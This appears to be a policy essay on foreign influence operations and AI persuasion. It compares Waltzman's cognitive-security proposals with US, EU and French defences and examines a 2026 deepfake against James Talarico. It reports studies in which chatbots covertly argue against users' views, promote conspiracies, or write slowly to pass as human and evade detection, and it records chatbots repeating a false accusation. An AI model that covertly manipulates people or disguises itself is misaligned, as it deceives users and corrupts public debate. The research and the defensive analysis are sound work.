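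| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and studied what it would have said in their place. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average gift by 21 pence over the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had long raised money for the charity increased it by about 7 pence.

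The AI's advantage seems to have come from writing more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. This fits the psychology Waltzman cited in 2017, especially the point about false evidence.

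An AI account could try to evade detection by writing short, slow messages to pass as human, and participants found the slowed AI more human-like. But it would then lose its advantage over a good debater in any single conversation, though it could still hold thousands of conversations at once.

Customization has mattered less than Waltzman expected. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes an earlier British study in which more than 42,000 people argued about politics with 19 language models. Including more facts made the models more persuasive, but tailoring arguments to people's attitudes and demographics added little. The study tested arguments, not faces, so Waltzman's 2022 scenario could still prove right.

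Most of the effect also wears off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect.

Few people outside experiments spend fifteen minutes talking to a chatbot that is trying to change their politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested influence closer to the hidden kind that worried Waltzman. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The hidden persuasion moved attitudes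 by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The open conversation was devoted to persuasion, whereas the hidden persuader had to wait for an opportunity, so the result doesn't show that secrecy weakens an argument. This is mostly reassuring. A one-point shift could decide a close election, but to achieve it across a whole electorate, an attacker would need control of a chatbot that most voters use. Few organisations have that control apart from the companies that make the chatbots.

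### Getting attention

Evidence from actual elections is also reassuring, though limited. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the evidence from 2024 and concluded that the large effects many people had predicted from generative AI did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, still found no sign in November 2026 that experimental results had carried over to the real world.

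In survey experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le's *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that the newest models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. US campaigns have begun experimenting with AI text messages, sometimes to persuade voters, as CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports. But a campaign still has to reach people before it can persuade them, and Simon thinks reaching them is the hard part. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per voter won over, including the cost of reaching people, against $100 for traditional methods, a saving that is useful to a campaign but not revolutionary.

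An influence operation can also succeed without changing anyone's mind. In the interview that Jackson and Hendrix published, Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson told Jackson about their study of Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that invents stories about Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy. Its operators post a story online, then use social media influencers to introduce it to communities that want to believe it. Eventually ordinary people repeat it without knowing where it came from.

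The stories accused Zelenskyy of corrupt spending on luxuries, so the researchers could track each one by its distinctive words. Nobody mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together until the Russians claimed that his wife had spent a million dollars on Cartier jewellery, and any discussion of that story had to use the word. The researchers counted what share of posts about Zelenskyy on X contained such words before and after each story appeared. Across 11 stories over a year and a half, the average share was about 8 percent in the week after a story appeared.

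That is a lot of attention, but the figure includes posts that call the Cartier story a lie, since they also contain the word "Cartier". The researchers also chose well-documented stories, which are probably more successful than undocumented ones. They acknowledge that they measured conversation rather than belief. Linvill argues that conversation can still matter because policymakers may mistake it for public opinion.

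The case favours the broader parts of Waltzman's 2015 agenda over simple bot detection. Even a perfect bot detector would miss a human influencer whom the Russians had recruited, or people who repeat the story in good faith. An analyst would have to trace the story across several sites to its source, which was one of the things Waltzman wanted researchers to learn to do.

### What he asked of companies

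Waltzman asked little of the platforms. At the 2017 hearing, Senator Mike Rounds asked how the government could protect its networks and encourage private owners to protect theirs. Waltzman replied that firms should tell each other about the attacks they suffer, but admitted that they are reluctant to because they don't want their shareholders to find out. The exchange, recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript, is about network security and doesn't set out a policy on false or misleading posts.

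The idea would carry over quite well. When a story starts on an obscure website, spreads on X and sends people to Google, each company sees only part of its path, and together they could see more. Clint Watts said more about content. In his written statement, he credited Facebook with removing up to 30,000 false accounts in the previous week and urged Twitter to follow the other platforms' example.

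Researchers also need data from social media companies, as Waltzman's agenda assumes. He blamed government lawyers for keeping this data from analysts. By 2026 its price was also a problem. Jackson noted that access had been cheaper and simpler when X was still Twitter. Warren said the Clemson method got around this by counting posts instead of collecting millions of them. The method worked because the Russians had chosen such unusual words, and it would be much less useful against a rumour in ordinary language.

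Waltzman made his last proposals three months before the release of ChatGPT, so they include nothing for the companies that build language models. These companies can make the model that does the persuading more truthful, which a social media platform can't do. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a model that argued either for it or against it. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and the truth had no consistent advantage. But models arguing for a conspiracy became much less persuasive when the researchers told them to use only accurate information, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote a conspiracy. An attacker could still run a model without such limits.

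### Educating the public

Waltzman said even less about media literacy, the ability to judge the source, purpose and reliability of what one reads, hears or sees. His 2015 draft says that internet operations could make people less susceptible to false information and more aware of outsiders trying to influence them, but it doesn't explain how. In his 2017 testimony, he proposed that the Center produce education and training materials. When Senator Nelson asked how to "inoculate the public", the other three witnesses answered and Waltzman did not. John Inglis came closest to recommending media literacy, saying that people should learn how information war works and what their own duties are in checking facts.

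This looks like a missed opportunity, because even very brief education can help. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a model instructed to change their views. Some first read a short warning that people can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in attitudes by about 48 percent. It did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI generally, so it was not simply making them cynical. Also telling people which way the model would argue made no significant difference.

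The absolute benefit is modest, since attitudes in the unwarned group moved by only about 8 points on a 100-point scale. The content of the warning also matters. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) covers an experiment on 60 British policy questions, in which telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect, while a plain label did little. Both experiments notified people just before they talked to a chatbot. A covert social media account would give no notice, so people would have to remember the lesson themselves.

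Waltzman compares the threat to a chronic disease, which is sensible because detectors go out of date and adversaries keep changing their methods. The comparison implies that defences need steady funding and should be judged by how much harm they prevent, not by whether they end the threat. But patients with a chronic disease manage much of their own daily care, while Waltzman's proposals leave nearly all the work of defence to specialists. If he had followed the comparison further, he would have given public education a larger place in his plan. That education would probably have to be repeated, but Orchinik and Rand tested only a single conversation, so their results can't show how often.

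## Government action and rival proposals compared

When Waltzman testified in 2017, the State Department's Global Engagement Center was already working against foreign propaganda. Over the next seven years the federal government added election-influence teams at the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. By the end of 2025 it had closed or cut back nearly all of them. None was the independent nonprofit he had asked for, but together they did much of the monitoring and warning he wanted.

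Federal agencies could respond quickly. On 24 October 2024, a video appeared that seemed to show someone in Pennsylvania tearing up ballots marked for Donald Trump. The next day, the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced that Russians had made it. Their announcement was close to the kind of alert Waltzman had in mind, except that it came from the government.

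### Why the offices closed

The Global Engagement Center lapsed in December 2024, when Congress did not renew its mandate. The State Department moved the work to a smaller office, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed in April 2025, as The Japan Times (2025) reported. He said the office had cost more than $50 million a year and had spent millions to "actively silence and censor" Americans, according to The Christian Post. House Foreign Affairs Committee Chairman Mast called it "an un-American assault on free speech" in the committee's *Chairman Mast Applauds Ending of Biden-Era Censorship Program* (2025).

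Rubio gave no evidence for the charge, as Security Management's *Trump Administration Shuts Down U.S. Office Tracking and Reporting Foreign Disinformation* pointed out. The best evidence is probably a December 2023 lawsuit by Texas and two conservative news sites, the Daily Wire and the Federalist. They said the center had funded and promoted companies whose poor ratings of the sites' journalism drove away advertisers. The sites went on publishing, so this was not censorship in the ordinary sense. But a government that helps pay for ratings of its critics has some influence over what those critics can afford to print. The news ratings that Clint Watts proposed in 2017 would have had the same problem if public money had paid for them.

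Democrats replied that the closure left Russia and China unopposed, according to KSL's *US State Department closing office aimed at countering foreign disinformation*. The advocacy group Issue One noted that both parties had supported the center during Trump's first term.

In August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that other offices would absorb the main functions of the intelligence agencies' Foreign Malign Influence Center. Her office's *Fact Sheet* presents the change as part of an effort to cut redundancy. Gabbard also said the previous administration had used the center to justify suppressing free speech. In The Week's *Gabbard slashing intelligence office workforce* (2025), Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, disputed that the center was redundant, because somebody had to reconcile the agencies' separate assessments and notify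 decision-makers. According to Just Security's *What Just Happened?*, the center was the last federal body dedicated to this work, since the administration had already shut related units at the FBI and the departments of State, Justice and Homeland Security.

The government continued to monitor foreign influence campaigns, but its public warnings had weakened. In October 2026 Gabbard's successor, Jay Clayton, gave a classified election briefing to Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees. They told reporters afterwards that Russia was spreading misinformation about Democratic candidates, but said they could not give details, according to KSL's *Lawmakers say US briefing showed Russia targeting Democrats with misinformation*. They also reported better access to intelligence under Clayton, according to DiMolfetta's *Russia targets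 Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms* (2026). Voters therefore heard about the campaign from two politicians whose own party was the target, which made the warning less persuasive.

Cooperation with the states and industry also weakened, according to people interviewed for *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Larry Norden of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, doubts that money alone would repair it. He said in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) that many local election officials would now refuse federal help because they no longer trust its source.

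All this supports Waltzman's proposal to put his Center outside the government. It also makes his plan for five years of full federal funding look risky, though a Center that opened in 2018 would have needed other donors by 2023, before the closures began. Independence doesn't protect a research group from politics either. The Stanford Internet Observatory, a university group that had tracked election rumours, shrank sharply in 2024 after facing lawsuits and a congressional investigation over accusations that it had helped the government to censor.

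### Two rival designs from 2021

Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, explained the restrictions on the military to a House subcommittee in April 2021 in more detail than Waltzman had. A Pentagon directive forbids information operations aimed at audiences in the United States, and a 2009 law bars the department from spending money on domestic propaganda without specific authority. Lin (2021) also said that in the campaign against Islamic State, a brigadier general or someone more junior could authorise an air strike, but an information operation needed approval from at least a major general, and anything on the internet or social media needed approval from the Pentagon.

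This supports Waltzman's complaint about paralysis better than the covert-action statute he relied on. It also suggests an easier remedy, because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directives and approval rules without waiting for Congress.

Lin agreed that the threat called for a response from the whole of society but disagreed about who should lead it. He thought the Defense Department incapable of organising such a response because its culture prizes firepower and its cyber commands did not seem to be looking for psychologists. When he searched federal job listings for "cyber command" that April, he found 87 openings, none of which asked for expertise connected to psychology. He wanted the department to defend the people it is clearly responsible for, the armed forces and their families, through training and civics lessons. He also argued that attacking an adversary's information space would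 do nothing to protect Americans. Waltzman had suggested that a Pentagon office study the law and that special forces help allies. Lin's narrower role for the department is easier to reconcile with civilian control.

Nina Jankowicz of the Wilson Center, a research institute, told the same hearing that the government needed one central point for intelligence and policy on disinformation, ideally in the White House. She thought the Global Engagement Center had too much to do, too little money and an uncertain reputation. Unlike Waltzman, Jankowicz (2021) wanted the departments of education and health to play a large part, because her research in Central and Eastern Europe had persuaded her that a country's resistance to disinformation depends on its schools, local media and civic knowledge.

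The next year Homeland Security set up a more modest body, the Disinformation Governance Board, to coordinate the department's own work, with Jankowicz as director. Critics compared it to Orwell's Ministry of Truth. The department paused the board within three weeks and abolished it that summer. The board had no power to remove anything, but its name was alarming and the department had not explained to the public what it would do. Waltzman's Center, which would have issued alerts about live campaigns, would have needed a much better public explanation.

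### Cognitive warfare and cognitive security

Congress has since returned to the subject through the Senate Armed Services Committee, which used its report on the fiscal 2026 defence bill to ask the Pentagon to define "cognitive warfare" and explain how it differs from information warfare and psychological operations. In *Defining Cognitive Warfare*, Rushing and Xu (2026) define it as a sustained contest over human decision-making in which each side adapts to the other. They would judge success by how quickly and coherently people decide under pressure rather than by how many saw a message.

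The request for a definition is narrower than the legal study Waltzman proposed, since a definition would not show which rules get in the way. But two of Rushing and Xu's conclusions resemble his. They want commanders to have messages cleared in advance, which might have prevented the three-day silence of the battalion in Operation Valhalla. They also want a single office to take the lead, because otherwise cognitive warfare could remain "everyone's concern and no one's responsibility".

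The Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office has also started a programme that will use commercial AI to detect an adversary's material, produce text, audio and video, and measure in real time how well the Pentagon's own stories work. Yin and Heng, who lead the Cognitive Security Task Force at Stanford, describe the programme in *Rethinking Cognitive Security in the Age of Generative AI*. Its aims closely resemble those of Waltzman's DARPA programme fifteen years ago.

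The task force uses Waltzman's term "cognitive security" more broadly than he does. Yin and Heng define it as protection against hazardous influence over how people perceive, reason, learn and judge. This definition covers Russian trolls, but also a chatbot that a lonely teenager becomes attached to, or a homework assistant that leaves a pupil unable to write. They plan a public inventory of features in AI products that someone could abuse, modelled on the lists of known software flaws used in computer security. They are also developing a school curriculum and tests for companies to run before releasing a product.

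The curriculum would supply some of the public education that Waltzman mostly left out. But the wider definition covers both foreign campaigns, whose source can be exposed, and problems such as a pupil's dependence on a homework tool, which may have no culprit. One institution would probably struggle to handle both well.

### Europe's laws and agencies

Waltzman proposed few duties for companies, but European governments have imposed them. *Information manipulation in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (Bentzen, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament, lists the main laws, including the Digital Services Act and the AI Act.

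The Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year these services must assess how they could harm elections and public debate, among other things, and take reasonable steps to reduce the risk. Outside auditors check the work, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover. The law does not make false statements illegal. Platforms must give users reasons when they remove a post, and users can appeal.

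The EU's Digital Services Act also requires platforms to share data with researchers, which is directly relevant to Waltzman's proposals. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, in part for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The law's weakness is that it gives the Commission, a political body, wide discretion over what counts as "reasonable steps".

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that build AI generators must mark the output in a form that software can detect, and anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose it. The disclosure duty is lighter for satire and art. As adopted in 2024, the act set these duties to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed giving companies whose generators were already on the market until February 2027 to add the mark.

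AI labels can address only part of the problem. Bentzen reports that even amid a record rise, AI figured in only 10 percent of European fact-checking articles in August 2025.

In November 2025 the European Commission announced the European Democracy Shield, a programme of measures rather than a single law. Its centrepiece is a European Centre for Democratic Resilience, where EU bodies and willing member states are to share warnings and expertise. The programme also supports fact-checkers and media literacy. It resembles Waltzman's whole-of-nation approach on a European scale, and participation in both is voluntary.

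France has come closest to testing the institution Waltzman wanted. In 2021 it set up VIGINUM, under the prime minister's defence and security secretariat, to look for foreign campaigns that spread misleading content by artificial means. Its analysts may collect public posts within limits set by decree, whereas Waltzman said American lawyers prevented such collection. An ethics and scientific committee, chaired by a member of France's highest administrative court, monitors their work. VIGINUM detects campaigns and publishes findings, but leaves any response to others, such as the foreign ministry.

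In May 2025 VIGINUM published an analysis of 77 operations by Storm-1516, the Russian campaign behind the invented stories about Zelenskyy's spending. So a standing agency in a democracy can do this work publicly and under supervision. But exposure evidently did not stop Storm-1516, which was still active in the autumn of 2026.

### Provenance, disclosure and AI companies' monitoring

Provenance standards instead help honest people prove where their files came from. Under the main standard, from a coalition that includes Adobe and Microsoft, a camera or program attaches a cryptographically signed record of when and how it made a file. Editing software adds each change to the record. If somebody alters the file without updating the record, the signature no longer matches. Such a record would have made the Army's film of Operation Valhalla harder to dispute, though the Army would still have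 had to release it.

A signature shows who vouched for a file, but the signer may be lying. Many websites also remove the signed record when users upload a picture, so a missing record doesn't show whether the picture is authentic.

More than twenty American states have passed laws on political deepfakes, and most of these require a label. Texas went further in 2019 and made it a crime to publish a deceptive deepfake video within 30 days of an election in order to hurt a candidate or sway the result. Some of these laws may not survive in court. In 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes as a violation of the First Amendment.

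Disclosure rules work best on people the state can identify and find. In June 2026 a conservative nonprofit released AI-generated advertisements attacking James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, as Tuquero (2026) reported in *How James Talarico’s opponents use AI to boost false claims*. A state can require such a group to add a label and fine it if it refuses, but it can't enforce that requirement against an anonymous account run on behalf of the Russian government.

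AI companies can sometimes observe an operation directly because the operators are their customers. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 fabricated stories for small and medium-sized news outlets (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). The company caught them only after legitimate outlets had published some of the work. Operators can also switch to a model that runs on their own machines, where no company monitors its use.

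| Defence | Who acts | What it covers | How it protects speech | Who checks the defender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waltzman's Center | A nonprofit, with federal money at first | Influence campaigns | It warns but cannot remove posts | He named nobody |
| The former US offices | Federal agencies | Foreign campaigns | Limits on influencing Americans | Congress and the courts |
| VIGINUM | The French prime minister's staff | Foreign campaigns that use artificial means | It cannot remove posts | An ethics and scientific committee |
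| Digital Services Act | Large platforms | Risks from how the service works | Reasons and appeals for removals | Auditors, the Commission, courts |
| AI Act labels | AI developers and professional users | Unmarked synthetic media | A lighter duty for satire and art | Regulators and courts |
| State deepfake laws | Whoever publishes the media | Deceptive media about candidates | The First Amendment | Courts |
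| Provenance records | Device makers, software firms, publishers | A file's history, not its truth | Use is voluntary | Anyone can test a signature |
| AI companies' monitoring | Model developers | What customers do with a model | Company policy | Hardly anyone outside the company |

On paper, the Center is among the least intrusive of these measures, but it and the AI companies' monitoring, which involves reading what customers type, are the only two with no meaningful outside check. Waltzman could have adopted most of the French arrangement, including the committee, without giving up anything he wanted the Center to do.

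### The Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an X account posted a video in which a young man seemed to say that Talarico, his former teacher, had sexually abused him. More than 850,000 people viewed it in a day before X suspended the account. By the next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation to people who asked about it. Jessica Brandt, a former director of the Foreign Malign Influence Center, gives this account in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

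The accusation was false. The video used the name of a real former pupil, who told Lead Stories on 21 October that he was not the man in it and that Talarico had never abused him (*Fact Check*, 2026). A detection tool rated both clips in the post more than 99 percent likely to be AI-generated. Darren Linvill of Clemson found that accounts sharing the recent material had earlier shared material from Storm-1516, according to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026). A week later, copies were still online, some with hundreds of shares.

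What follows is analysis: it asks what each defence could have done with this video, and nobody can rerun the day to find out.

Waltzman's alert team could quickly have telephoned the former pupil and looked up what the accounts had shared before, as Lead Stories and Linvill did without special powers. The team could have published the denial within hours and left the question of Russia until the evidence was firmer, because voters needed the denial more. With luck, it might have beaten the fact-checkers by half a day, when the video was gaining most of its viewers. But an alert repeats the accusation to people who have not heard it. This one would also have helped a Democrat in a close race, and the Center would have had trouble convincing people unless it had a record of alerts that helped Republicans.

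A labelling rule would not have made Storm-1516 label its own forgery, and the threat of a Texas prosecution means little in Russia. A hidden mark from the generator could have helped if the operators had used a product that adds one, if the mark had survived editing, and if X had looked for it. Even then, a "made with AI" label would not have shown viewers that the accusation was false. A second video that autumn, aimed at the Ohio candidate Sherrod Brown, used real photographs of former staff members in a mock newscast. MPR News quotes the deepfake expert Hany Farid calling it a "fairly low-tech fake", and a rule about AI might barely have applied to it.

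X had the most power over the outcome but acted only after the post had 850,000 views. A platform with a European-style duty to reduce election risks could have stopped recommending the post while someone checked it, then searched for copies once it had decided to remove the original. The Digital Services Act, which imposes this duty, protects users in the EU, so it did not cover Texans. A platform that holds back every unproven accusation before an election will also hold back true ones. Briefly delaying recommendations while leaving the post visible would limit that harm.

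**An AI company's safeguards.** If the operators made the video with a commercial product, the company could have refused to animate a real person's photograph, or traced the account afterwards. Nobody has publicly identified the tool. Intervening in the chatbots' answers is more promising. Brandt blames a "data void", the period when a false claim is online and no reliable source has yet answered it. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that in an earlier test chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods from China, Iran and Russia, though AI summaries above search results did worse. This fits Brandt's explanation, because fact-checkers already knew those stories were false, while the Talarico video was new.

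Google's AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the accusation, and software can check for that before it shows an answer. A company could also require more than one anonymous post before its chatbot repeats a serious charge against a candidate. Anyone who asked about Talarico that morning would then have learned that no established news outlet had reported the accusation.
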